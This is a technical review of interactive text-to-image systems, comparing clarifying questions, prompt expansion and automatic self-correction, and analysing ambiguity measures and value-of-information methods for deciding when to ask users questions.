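| Method | Similarity to prompt | Similarity to reference image | Human votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
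| First prompt only | 0.100 | 0.570 | 3.0 |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.162 | 0.647 | 6.2 |
| Internal process only | 0.220 | 0.712 | 12.0 |
| Conversation only | 0.281 | 0.753 | 25.8 |
| Twin-Co (both) | 0.338 | 0.812 | 33.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the conversation, which is expected because only the methods with a conversation received new information from the user. The vote percentages call for some caution because they add up to 120.5 percent when the four other methods in the comparison are included, so they cannot be shares of a single vote.

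Wang and colleagues also excluded very complex prompts, after finding that the system succeeded with 65 percent of them, compared with 92 percent of simple ones. The excluded prompts may have included some of those that most need clarification.

Twenty people then completed 30 conversations each. The most common number of rounds before they were satisfied was four, but only 21.1 percent of conversations ended there, so the figure does not show that most people finish within four rounds. A separate comparison shows how the results changed with the number of turns:

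| Turns | Time (minutes) | User satisfaction (%) | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 70 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 9 | 85 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 11 | 87 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 12 | 88 | 0.34 |

Going from two turns to four takes three more minutes and raises satisfaction by 15 points. Going from four to eight takes another three minutes but adds only three points, even though the similarity score keeps rising at about the same rate. The later corrections evidently improved the measured match in ways that mattered little to users.

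### What one turn reveals and costs

Unlike an answer in words, a choice from a fixed set of options has an upper limit on how much information it can reveal. Picking one of four columns gives at most 2 bits. Selecting one or more of nine pictures gives up to just under 9 bits, because there are 511 possible selections.

| System | Pictures per turn | User's reaction | Most that one turn can reveal |
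|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* | 2 | Picks one | 1 bit |
| PASTA | 16 | Picks one of four columns | 2 bits, plus an optional comment |
| APPO | 9 | Selects one or more | Just under 9 bits |
| Twin-Co | 1 | Writes a reply | No fixed limit |

A breakfast prompt with ten open details and four equally likely values for each leaves 20 bits of information to settle. Five choices in PASTA supply at most 10 bits. In practice, some values are much more likely than others, and a good model of users' tastes can fill in part of the rest. Still, someone who knows what they want and can say it will communicate faster in words than by choosing pictures. The reply "Japanese, at a low table, with the grandmother pouring tea" settles several details at once and leaves no doubt about which ones the user cares about.

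Showing users pictures works better for effects that few of them could name, such as "heavy impasto, visible knife palette strokes", a phrase from one of the final APPO prompts.

The three systems also differ in how much image generation, training and user effort they need. PASTA draws 80 pictures per session, and its agent needed thousands of recorded sessions to learn to choose slates well. APPO draws up to 36 pictures in four rounds and needs no training of its own. Twin-Co's user looks at only one picture per turn but has to write something each time, and four turns took nine minutes.

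### Drift from the first request

When each prompt builds on the last, small changes accumulate. In the PASTA example with the train, the simulated user first chose the version "Railroad journey, scenic view." Some candidates for the next turn described railway tracks in a green valley or running to the horizon, with no train, even though the instructions require the language model to keep every version consistent with the original prompt.

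APPO checks for missing objects, but details still disappeared in sessions where participants were satisfied with the final picture. One participant asked for a winter forest with the sun reflected in a river, and the final prompt described the forest as moonlit. Another asked for a red dragon with its wings open, and the final prompt mentioned metallic scales and a molten sunset but no wings. The details may not have mattered to them, or the generator may have drawn open wings anyway. The study hid the prompts, so a user who needed sunlight could not have asked for it and would have had to wait for a sunlit picture to appear.

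Twin-Co is less prone to this problem because it summarises the whole conversation at each turn, including the first request. Wang and colleagues also found that editing the existing picture led to higher user satisfaction than drawing a new one (90 percent compared with 78). Editing keeps the parts the user has already accepted.

### Settling early on an acceptable picture

APPO's random changes keep the program from settling too early, but they cannot stop the user from doing so. A participant who sees a fairly good crossroads has to decide whether a better one is worth another 20 seconds and nine more pictures, and many people will reasonably stop. A small number of rounds may therefore mean that APPO found the right picture quickly or that people settled for a worse one. Li and colleagues relied on each participant's own judgement of when a picture was good enough. Having independent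 raters compare the final pictures with the targets in the first task would have helped to separate the two explanations.

PASTA's raters always completed five turns, so the results do not show when they would have stopped. A system rewarded only for the fifth picture could do badly with people who leave after the second, because it may spend the early turns learning what they like. Nabati and colleagues also tested a reward at every turn, though only with simulated users. That would suit impatient people better, but the system would explore less.

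### Taste mistaken for intent

A choice can reflect what someone likes in general, what they need this time, or simply which picture came out best. PASTA's raters were told to consider both the quality of the best picture and how well it fitted their request. A rater who wanted pancakes might therefore pick a beautifully drawn picture of porridge on a balcony if the pancake picture showed hands with six fingers. The choice model would then count that choice as a preference for porridge or balconies.

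User types can add to the confusion because each type combines many preferences. Suppose someone needs a photograph of a breakfast table for a furniture catalogue and picks photographs twice. PASTA may assign them to a type that likes photographs, and if people of that type also tend to like dark, dramatic lighting, it will favour prompts that include it. That may suit the average person who picks photographs, but a catalogue needs to show the table clearly.

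PASTA starts each session without knowing the user's type, so a wrong guess about it affects only one picture. Li and colleagues suggest reusing successful prompts from earlier tasks, for example to give a designer the colours they usually favour. This would save turns when the new job resembles the old ones, but otherwise the designer would have to reject their usual colours before the system could find out what they want.

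APPO has a related problem within a single session, because it assumes that the user's aims stay the same. If someone selects sepia pictures for two rounds and then decides on bright colours, the history that the language model summarises before each rewrite still contains the sepia choices. Li and colleagues propose giving recent choices more weight. That would help people who change their minds but discard information from those who knew what they wanted from the start.

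## The case for guessing and letting the user correct

A simpler system than PASTA or APPO draws one picture from its best guess and waits for the user to point out what is wrong. The main argument for this approach is that most details a prompt omits do not matter to the person who wrote it. Suppose "a family having breakfast" leaves ten details open, the user cares about two of them, and the system guesses each one correctly half the time. On average, the first picture will contain one mistake the user minds. Correcting it takes a sentence, while asking about every open detail would require ten answers, eight of them unnecessary. A system that ranked its questions well could skip most of those eight, but it would have to identify which two details mattered.

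A draft can also be quick. In *T2I-Copilot*'s tests, the commercial generator FLUX1.1-pro took 3.4 seconds per picture, about as long as it takes to read a question. The picture shows the system's guesses about all ten details at once. A user who sees pancakes at an oak table and replies "porridge, and put them on the balcony" has settled the food and the setting, and has probably accepted the rest. Even a badly wrong picture is useful, because the user does not have to work out in advance what the prompt left open.

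Guessing and letting the user correct works only if users notice the mistakes they care about and the system can fix them without spoiling the rest of the picture. It also depends on the quality of the first guess, which many systems leave to a language model.

### How prompt expansion works

In prompt expansion, a language model automatically rewrites a short prompt into a detailed one, following a standing instruction. The image generator then receives the rewrite instead of the user's words. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) prints such an instruction in full. Under this instruction, the language model should begin with the original prompt where possible, add details after it, and return a single description of 15 to 80 words. For example, it might add pancakes, a wooden table and morning sunlight to "A family having breakfast".

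In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to rewrite prompts for image generators. They first trained it on prompts that people had carefully written, then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that led to more attractive pictures while keeping to the user's request. Kandinsky 3.0 added a similar step a year later. The *Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report* (2023) explains that good pictures often required long, redundant prompts, which ordinary users do not write. DALL-E 3 also revised prompts, and Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes a `revised_prompt` field for the new wording. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from Azure on March 4, 2026.

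More recent work gives a technical reason for expanding prompts. According to *i1* (2026), training on long captions produces a generator that is stronger overall but does poorly on short prompts. Expanding a short prompt makes it resemble the training captions. A system that asks clarifying questions may also need expansion, because even a clarified prompt such as "a family having a Japanese breakfast" is still short.

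The instruction given to the language model largely determines how much it guesses. *PromptSMC* (2026) includes three versions of this instruction. The constrained one forbids new objects and attributes and allows changes only to the wording and the photographic presentation. The minimal one calls for a rephrasing with no added details. The extensive one calls for more detail "while keeping the original intent", but the language model has no access to the intent, so it can only avoid contradicting the prompt. Some instructions force particular guesses. The one in *PromptEnhancer* (2025) requires every description to end by identifying a style, so the language model has to choose one even if the user never mentioned a style.

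### One expansion or several

A single expansion commits the system to one version of the picture. *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation* (Datta, Ku and colleagues, 2023) instead uses expansion to produce variety. Its system samples text for the "uncommitted aspects" of the picture, meaning whatever the prompt leaves open, so one expansion might describe a watercolour and another a photograph.

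Several sampled expansions may still miss a reading of the prompt. In an example from *T2I-Copilot*, "The Mustang thundered across the open plain", the Mustang could be a horse or a car. If a language model described a car nine times out of ten, four independent expansions would probably all describe a car. A model that first listed the readings and then wrote one expansion for each would include both every time.

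Underspecified prompts have too many possible pictures to show them all, but a few expansions can still be informative. If ten details are open and each has four plausible values, four expansions could together show every value once. They would almost certainly miss the exact combination the user wants, but the user could reply "the food from the second picture and the balcony from the third". The APPO participant who wanted to combine features from different pictures had no way to give this kind of reply.

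*Expandora* (2025) lets the user choose which part of a prompt to vary. The user marks that part, and a language model writes 200 variations of it, half literal and half more inventive. Someone who cares about the table could mark "breakfast table" and leave the family unmarked.

Much of this variety disappears if the system silently picks one expansion. The language model given the 2025 instruction for descriptions of 15 to 80 words ran at a temperature of 0.01. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, so at 0.01 the model writes nearly the same expansion every time. A user who generates the image again still gets pancakes, even though the generator starts from new noise. The user also can't tell whether the pancakes came from the language model's expansion, in which case a different expansion would change them, or from the image generator's own tendencies.

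### Expansion and words with two meanings

Kaskov and colleagues tested whether expanding a prompt prevents pictures that mix two meanings of a homonym. They had a language model expand each of their 171 words 50 times, then used the image generator PixArt Alpha to make a picture from each expansion. For the Russian terms, the language model expanded the prompt in Russian, a translation program translated the result into English, and Playground 2.5 generated the pictures.

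| Test | Measure | Without expansion (%) | With expansion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words, human labels | Two or more meanings | 5.54 | 5.03 |
| English words, automatic labels | Two or more meanings | 9.58 | 5.66 |
| Russian terms | Two or more meanings | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| Russian terms | Unintended meaning | 50 | 22 |

For the English words, human ratings showed much less improvement than the automatic judge's ratings did. The human figures differ by about half a percentage point, or roughly 40 pictures out of 8,550. If each picture counts as an independent trial, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The automatic judge's ratings had matched people's poorly in the main experiment, so its 41 percent reduction is weak evidence.

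The Russian results are more convincing, and they show when a guess can be reliable. The Russian word for a metal nail makes the intended meaning clear, so a language model can add a hammer to the prompt before translation hides that meaning. When the prompt has only the English word "nail", an expansion can settle on one meaning, which helps to avoid a picture of two, but that meaning may be wrong. The English test did not measure how often this happened, because nobody had specified an intended meaning. Even for the Russian terms, more than a fifth of the pictures showed an unintended meaning.

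### A system that can ask or guess

T2I-Copilot combines the two approaches. One setting determines whether the user or a language model answers the Input Interpreter's questions. A second setting, the creativity level, controls how much the system adds. At "low" it keeps strictly to the user's input, at "medium" it makes reasonable assumptions, and at "high" it fills in details freely.

One example in *T2I-Copilot* begins with a 16-word prompt for two cupcakes, one of them on a plate. The Input Interpreter flags the type of plate as unspecified and suggests asking whether it should be marble or plastic. In automatic mode, it fills in "a simple white ceramic plate". The finished prompt is 107 words and also describes the kitchen table, the light and the look of a food blog. The first picture still leaves out the second cupcake, which the user had requested.

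The system caught this mistake because its Quality Evaluator grades every picture on ten points, six for aesthetics and four for agreement with the prompt. If the average is below 8 out of 10, the evaluator suggests improvements, and the system edits the picture or draws a new one, up to three times. It needed an average of 1.5 turns per picture.

A system can resolve some ambiguities without asking the user. In "A Mustang galloping across a field", the verb shows that the Mustang is a horse. Two of the generators in the comparison still drew a Ford, while the Input Interpreter inferred the right meaning from the sentence. But reasoning can't determine which flag to draw in "An astronaut with a flag patch drifting in space". Without clarification, Google's Imagen 3 drew a US flag and HunyuanDiT drew a Chinese one.

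The main test used GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts. Its "advanced" prompts involve counting, comparison or logic, such as a request for a dog without a collar. The scores are VQAScores.

| Version | Basic prompts | Advanced prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, the underlying generator | 0.864 | 0.646 | 0.745 |
| Without the Input Interpreter | 0.864 | 0.646 | 0.745 |
| Without the Quality Evaluator | 0.888 | 0.736 | 0.805 |
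| Complete system, automatic | 0.892 | 0.747 | 0.813 |
| Complete system, human feedback | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.839 |

(The published overall score without the Input Interpreter is 0.755, the plain average of the two groups. The table weights it by the number of prompts, as in the other rows.)

Nearly all of the automatic gain comes from the Input Interpreter. Automatic checking adds only 0.008, while feedback from a person adds 0.034 over no checking. This supports the idea that people are good at correcting pictures. In the printed examples, though, people point out what the generator missed in the prompt, such as a missing photographer. They gave this feedback after seeing the picture, so the experiment did not test whether having people answer the Input Interpreter's questions beforehand works better than letting a language model answer them.

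GenAI-Bench also compares each picture with the wording of the prompt. An astronaut with a Chinese flag scores as well as one with a US flag, whichever the user had in mind. The automatic results therefore show that expansion helps a generator follow the prompt, but not how often the added details match what the user wanted. The user study has the same limitation. Volunteers compared 33 pairs of pictures and preferred T2I-Copilot's 94.5 percent of the time for agreement with the prompt and 77.7 percent of the time for appearance.

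With GPT-4o-mini as its language model, the system took an average of 46 seconds per picture, about half of it for the language model. At that speed, a wrong guess wastes much more of the user's time than it does with a 3.4-second draft.

The paper's pseudocode also collects user feedback only when the automatic grade is too low, although according to the text users can request changes whatever the grade. Under the pseudocode, a beautiful picture with the wrong flag could get a high grade and end the session.

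### Checking without the user

If a system could find its own mistakes, the user would have fewer to correct. *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to draw a picture, check it and edit it. The model summarises the prompt, keeping what it can verify in a picture, such as objects, colours and counts. It then splits the summary into separate requirements and checks each one. If the prompt specifies a pink oven and three plates but the picture shows a white oven and two plates, the model combines both corrections into one editing instruction.

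On GenEval++, a benchmark of complex prompts, correcting the first picture raised the score from 0.379 to 0.464 after one correction and 0.491 after two. The first picture took 6.3 seconds, and the total after two corrections was 30 seconds.

The summary leaves out words such as "beautiful" and "vibrant" because the model cannot check them reliably. To measure how much this removes, Kim and colleagues identified vague expressions in the prompts of another benchmark, DPGBench, using published ratings of how concrete words are. In the first round of checking, the summary dropped 92.6 percent of these expressions, and the next step dropped 79.9 percent of the rest, for a total of about 98.5 percent. If the prompt is "a cosy family breakfast", "cosy" can influence the first picture, but the model will almost certainly never check whether the picture looks cosy.

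Prompts with vague expressions still scored almost as well as the others, at 84.8 compared with 85.2 after two corrections. However, DPGBench also grades pictures with a visual question-answering model, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a kitchen looked cosy to the person who asked for it. People are also most likely to differ in how they interpret vague words, so the user's own correction is most valuable there.

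People may also be better at some of the checks that FiRe does make. Kim and colleagues examined 543 failed pictures and traced 76 percent of the failures to the checking step, compared with 14 percent to editing. Many involved counting, and a user who asked for three plates can usually see when there are only two.

Corrections are fairly safe for the rest of the picture. Of 1,120 pictures on GenEval++, the first round of corrections turned 34 from correct to incorrect, and the second round turned 16. Outside the areas that needed changing, the similarity between the original and edited pictures was 0.92, compared with 0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. A user who makes many corrections should still check that earlier details have survived.

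### What OpenAI's image tools do

OpenAI's documentation describes a similar routine of guessing and correcting. When a developer uses the image generation tool, a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt to improve the result, and the developer can read the new wording in the `revised_prompt` field. The model also decides whether to create a new image or edit one already in the conversation, unless the developer specifies which.

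OpenAI's interface returns one picture by default, but a developer can request several at once. If those pictures all come from the same revised prompt, they reflect the same guesses about what the user meant, so requesting more pictures does not necessarily produce more interpretations of the request.

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises people to start by describing the subject, composition, style and constraints. For edits, they should say what to change and what to keep, then "refine one thing at a time and inspect the result". This makes it easier to see what each correction did, but each mistake then takes its own round to fix. The guide recommends a smaller model, Flare, when speed matters most and a larger one, Sunburst, for more detail or precise edits.

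None of these settings makes the model ask a clarifying question before it generates an image. But they control a service that other companies build into their products, and those products could ask the user questions before sending the request.

### Whose defaults?

When a system guesses silently, everyone who leaves a detail open gets the same default, such as a white plate, a US flag or a doctor of a particular apparent sex. Only people who want something else have to correct it, and they have to do so again and again. Some will not notice the default, since a detail like a small flag on an astronaut's sleeve may go unseen until the poster is on the wall.

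The usual reply is that a system can show its guesses and let the user edit them. *Promptify* (2023) suggests subjects and styles for a picture, and users can steer these suggestions and add them to their prompts. In a study with 14 participants, people made more appealing pictures on their first attempt with Promptify than with a widely used alternative, and with less mental effort. Products built with OpenAI's tools could similarly show users the revised prompt, but only if their developers choose to.

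Displaying a long prompt may not be enough to let users correct it. Few people would read 107 words about cupcakes to find the one detail they disagree with, and nothing in the text marks which details were guesses. T2I-Copilot's report is more useful because it lists the assumptions separately. A user could see "plate: white ceramic" and change it without reading about the lighting.

Defaults also remain with expansion off. The image generator then determines the flag, and that default does not appear in any text the user could edit.

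A system can also use different defaults for different people. *Tailored Visions* (2023) criticises general rewriting for adding arbitrary tags such as "digital art" or tedious detail, and rewrites each prompt using that user's earlier prompts. Someone who has often asked for Japanese food might get a Japanese breakfast without asking for one, but a new user has no history to draw on.

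## When a question is worth asking

T2I-Copilot has a single setting for whether to ask or guess, and it applies to every prompt. A client would expect an illustrator to ask about some requests and start on others without asking. To do the same, a system has to detect when a prompt needs a question, choose the most useful one, and stop when another would burden the user more than it would help.

### Differences between pictures

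If a generator draws a prompt differently each time, the prompt probably leaves something open. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea and several alternatives, and distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the prompt. If someone mistypes "fish" as "fis", the generator may draw a fish or a fist, because the prompt allows both. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the generator has learned. If its training included no images of Kishida Fumio, a former prime minister of Japan, it has no basis for drawing his face, even though a request for him is clear. A clarifying question can resolve the first kind of uncertainty but not the second, because the user's answer doesn't supply the missing training.

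The simplest method Franchi and colleagues tried for estimating uncertainty generates two pictures from the same prompt and measures how much they differ. The researchers compared its estimates for 2,000 vague prompts, each "An image of" followed by the name of an animal or object, with its estimates for a set of detailed prompts. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vague prompt gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen detailed one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel scored an average of 59 percent across four generators, and a measure of perceived likeness averaged 51 percent. Pixel differences are a poor guide to meaning because, as Franchi and colleagues point out, swapping a zebra's black and white stripes changes the pixels enormously, but the picture still shows a zebra.

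The PUNC method uses a language model that can read images to caption one finished picture, then compares the caption with the prompt. Precision is the share of things in the caption that the prompt also mentions, and recall is the share of things in the prompt that also appear in the caption. Suppose the prompt is "a family having breakfast" and the caption mentions a family, breakfast, pancakes, an oak table and a window. Precision is 2/5, because the generator added three things, and recall is 1, because nothing is missing. Low precision suggests that the prompt left details open, while low recall suggests that the generator could not draw what the user requested. Only the first case calls for a question, but Twin-Co's ambiguity score mixes the two.

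On the vague prompts, precision had an AUROC of almost 100 percent with ROUGE, which matches words, but only 59 percent with BERTScore, which compares meanings. Prompt length probably explains much of the near-perfect result, since a five-word prompt can match only a few words of a long caption, whatever the picture shows. The near-perfect result also did not carry over to other kinds of omission. When the researchers added spelling mistakes to detailed prompts and then deleted half the words, precision had an AUROC of 35 percent with ROUGE, which is worse than guessing, and 74 percent with BERTScore.

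PUNC needs a finished picture before it can estimate anything. In *EMoE*, Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) get a signal earlier, from generators that contain several specialised sub-networks called experts. They found that disagreement between the experts helps predict which prompts will produce poorly matching pictures. However, they use this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, so a high value points to a gap in the generator's knowledge rather than to anything the user left out.

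All methods that compare pictures from one prompt also depend on the generator's defaults. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) shows that pictures from short prompts vary widely and those from long prompts vary much less, so the spread responds to how much a prompt leaves open. But the spread reflects only the details that a generator varies by default. In the experiment by Rassin and colleagues where 98 percent of the cookies were round, it would suggest that the user had already chosen the shape.

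### Differences between readings

A language model can list the possible readings of a prompt before an image model draws anything. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should measure ambiguity from such a list. In their method, a language model writes several clarified versions of the request, and the program groups those with the same meaning. The ambiguity score is the entropy of the groups, where each group's probability is its share of the versions.

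For "The man picked up the bat", the model might write three versions about sports equipment and two about an animal, which gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. The program can also have a language model estimate how likely each reading is, which helps when one reading is much more natural than the others.

Earlier methods have a model respond to each clarified version and then compare the responses. Nahum and colleagues prove that this can both hide ambiguity and exaggerate it, and the same would apply to pictures. A generator that cannot draw a flying elephant would leave the elephant on the ground under both readings of "An elephant and a bird flying", so the pictures would hide the ambiguity. Conversely, "a dog in a park" and "a park with a dog in it" mean the same thing but may produce different pictures, which would suggest an ambiguity that does not exist.

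Nahum and colleagues tested their method on questions in text, questions about images, and requests for database queries. It detected ambiguous requests with an average AUROC of 63.3 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for methods that also generate answers, and it produced 4 to 26 times less text. Both scores are much closer to guessing than to perfect detection. If detection were no better for image prompts, a system that asked a question whenever it flagged a prompt as ambiguous would ask many needless questions and miss many useful ones.

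Even a perfect measure of spread would not show whether a detail matters. Ten pictures of a zebra have ten different stripe patterns, but hardly anyone wants to be asked about them. Two readings can also lead to the same picture. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the tallest building in the world, where "tallest" may refer to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. If the same building is tallest by both measures, a system can draw it without knowing which one the user meant.

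### The value of an answer

The value of information avoids this problem because it measures how much an answer would improve the result. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of asking a question $a$ as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[G(h, a, o)\right] - G(h), \qquad \text{where } G(h) = \max_{y} \mathbb{E}[U_u(y) \mid h].$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's answer, and $y$ is the description that the system sends to the image generator. The utility $U_u(y)$ measures how well that description serves user $u$. $G(h)$ is the best result the system can expect if it stops and picks the most promising description. $G(h, a, o)$ is the best result it can expect once it has the answer. Since the system doesn't know the answer in advance, it averages $G(h, a, o)$ over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

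If every answer would lead to the same description, the two terms are equal and the question has no value. The value is never negative, because a system can always disregard an answer. The formula therefore gives no reason to stop asking unless it also subtracts the user's effort.

Suppose a breakfast prompt leaves two details open. The food is either porridge or pancakes, with a weight of 0.6, and the tablecloth is either white or blue, with a weight of 0.1. The two options for each detail are equally likely. The prompt settles everything else, which has a weight of 0.3. A guess is right half the time, so the expected utility without questions is $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.65$. Each question subtracts 0.10 from the utility for the user's effort.

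| Questions | Expected utility | Cost | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Food | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Tablecloth | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A question about the food gains 0.30 and one about the tablecloth gains 0.05, so only the food is worth asking about. The two details are equally uncertain, so the gains differ only because the weights do. But if 90 percent of users with this prompt wanted pancakes, the system would guess pancakes and be wrong only one time in ten. The question about the food would then gain only 0.06, and the system should not ask either question.

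When utility is a sum of weights like this, the value of asking about a detail is its weight times the chance that the best guess is wrong,

$$V = w\,(1 - p_{\max}),$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely value. This can lead to a different order from the score in the belief-graph and APE sections, which multiplies importance by entropy. Compare a detail that has eight equally likely values and a weight of 0.2 with one that has two equally likely values and a weight of 0.4. The entropy score puts the eight-valued detail first, at 0.6 to 0.4. The value of information puts the two-valued detail first, at 0.20 to 0.175. Entropy keeps growing with the number of options, but a wrong guess about the wood of a table does equal harm whether there were two woods to choose from or eight.

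The 0.10 penalty for asking is also invented, and a real system would need some way to set it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with the more common practice of asking when a model's confidence falls below a threshold. A threshold needs tuning for each task, and it treats a trivial detail the same as a serious one. Their method asks when the expected gain exceeds the effort for the user. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when the penalty for asking was high. The method has no threshold to tune, but it still has to express the user's effort in the same units as the benefit. People can at least agree roughly on how bad a mistaken medical diagnosis is, but it is harder to judge how much typing is justified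 to make sure a tablecloth in an image is blue.

### Training a model to ask

Nobody can calculate the full formula for a real breakfast scene, because that would require the probability of every possible answer and the utility of every possible description. Pranav M R and colleagues therefore trained a language model to ask questions that lead to good results, without calculating each question's value.

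The training used their hidden-detail test, with photographs and human-written descriptions from the DOCCI collection. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a fast, inexpensive language model, gave each detail a weight between 0 and 1. Of the first 2,000 suitable descriptions, the researchers kept the 479 that contained at least 20 details. They used 290 for training, 111 to choose the best version of the trained model, and 78 for the final test.

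In one test case, the request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a tall pole and two birds on a light pole. It leaves out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign (weight 0.9), the direction they face (0.7), the blue sky (0.7) and a tree (0.5). If the model asks what the sign shows and the simulated user mentions the horse and buggy, the model can then ask which way they face. Those two answers recover 2 of the 8 details (25 percent), or 1.6 of 5.4 by weight (30 percent).

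The trained model was Qwen3-8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, it held 32 separate conversations about each of eight requests. In each conversation, it asked one question for every hidden detail, then wrote a final description. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in that description. The training program compared each reward with the average for the same request. If the average was 0.50 and one conversation scored 0.75, the program made that conversation's questions and description more likely. Details that the model could guess from the request appeared in most of the 32 descriptions, so including them did little to raise a reward above the average.

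This reward is closely related to the value of information. Let $E_t$ be the expected utility after $t$ answers. The value of question $t$ is $E_t - E_{t-1}$, and over $n$ questions these values add up to

$$(E_1 - E_0) + (E_2 - E_1) + \dots + (E_n - E_{n-1}) = E_n - E_0.$$

For a given request, $E_0$ is fixed, so raising the final result also raises the total value of the questions, assuming the model uses the answers well when it writes the description. This leaves out any burden on the user, since the reward did not depend on how long a question took to answer.

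### What the training changed

The table gives the percentage of hidden details that appear in the final description. One version of the model was trained with patient simulated users, who answer every question, and the other with impatient users, who may quit at any point. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published differences between conditions.

| Test condition | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
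|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| Model decides when to stop, patient user | about 12 | about 70 | about 63 |
| Model decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13 | 61.9 | 57.7 |

With a patient user, asking questions adds about 13 points for the untrained model and about 65 points for the version trained with patient users. The two do about equally well without questions, so the training improved the model's questions and its use of the answers but did little for its guesses when it doesn't ask.

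The trained models also asked for more at a time. Their questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average, and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer. In tests where the models decided when to stop, the trained versions recovered 45 to 58 points more than the untrained one. Adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and descriptions reduced this advantage to 6 to 17 points. The adjustment may go too far, because good questions draw out fuller answers. Still, it suggests that much of the gain came from longer exchanges, which take more effort to read and answer.

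Longer questions could also have led the simulated user to reveal several details at once, although it was instructed to give one at a time. Pranav M R and colleagues checked 667 answers to the version trained with patient users. The answers contained an average of 1.06 hidden details, and 31 percent contained two or more despite this instruction. The model had asked for 18 percent of the details specifically and for 81 percent by topic, for example by asking about the sign without naming the horse. The simulated user volunteered the other 1 percent.

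That check shares a weakness with the whole experiment, which is that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite split the descriptions, hid the details, played the user, judged the results and audited the answers. If it interprets a phrase unusually, it will do so in every role, and the model in training may learn to write for that interpretation. The judge also reads the final description without seeing a picture. However, when the researchers used an image generator to draw the descriptions, the trained versions came closer to the reference photographs in every condition, which makes it less likely that they had only learned to score well with the judge. The same researchers' study with 76 people is a more independent test.

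The 50-point improvement is also measured only against the same small model, Qwen3-8B, before training. A larger model might ask better questions without special training, but the experiment includes neither a larger model nor any of Hahn and colleagues' agents. The result shows that this kind of training works for Qwen3-8B, but not that a trained small model is the best system for asking questions.

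Finally, the score measures usefulness as the recovery of hidden details, and the reward gave them all equal weight. The importance weights only made important details more likely to be hidden. Scores with and without the weights ranked the conditions in the same order. In the caution-sign example, the weights range only from 0.5 to 0.9, so they could hardly have changed much. They also come from a language model that was given the description but not the picture's purpose. The furniture catalogue needs a system that asks about the table and ignores the toast, but this reward doesn't train a model to do that.

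### Users who may leave

Pranav M R and colleagues expected that training with impatient users might teach the model to ask its most valuable questions early. They drew the number of questions $p$ that an impatient user would answer from the distribution

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5},$$

where $B$ is the question budget, the largest number of questions the model may ask. With a budget of ten, there is a 35 percent chance that the user answers five questions or fewer.

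Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit. When tested with impatient users, the version trained with them recovered 65.9 percent of the details, slightly less than the 69.1 percent for the version trained with patient users. This may be because all details were weighted equally. If the blue sky counts as much as the horse and buggy, a model gains nothing by asking about the horse first. It can only gain by starting with questions that bring in several details at once, and training with patient users rewards such questions too.

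Real users probably don't quit at random. They may stay as long as the questions seem useful and leave once they think the system knows enough. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing. The simulated user would then quit sooner if a model began with trivial questions.

### When to stop

Most of the systems so far stop asking questions when they reach a fixed limit or when the user ends the exchange. Hahn and colleagues' agents stop after at most 15 turns, and APE continues until the user clicks "Submit". Another rule, based on the value of information, is to stop when no remaining question is expected to help enough to justify asking it.

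Applied to one question at a time, this rule can stop too early. Suppose four details are open, each with two equally likely values, but only one of them matters, with a weight of 0.6. Which one matters depends on the picture's purpose, and four purposes are equally likely. Each question again carries a penalty of 0.10. Asking about any one detail gains only $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.075$. Asking about the purpose gains nothing by itself, because the system still has to guess the detail. Under the rule, the system therefore asks nothing. Yet asking about the purpose and then about the detail that matters would gain 0.30 for a total penalty of 0.20. Pranav M R and colleagues note that earlier researchers studying how to elicit preferences recognised this problem, and that it makes the full calculation much harder because a system has to consider whole sequences of questions.

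Their own models stopped early because they never practised deciding when to stop. During training, the number of questions was fixed or depended on the user's patience. The average request had 8.6 hidden details, and in the final test the models could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. With a patient user, the version trained with patient users asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and its recovery fell by about 8 points. The version trained with impatient users asked 4.8 fewer, and its recovery fell by about 13 points. The untrained model rarely asked anything and did no better than when it couldn't ask.

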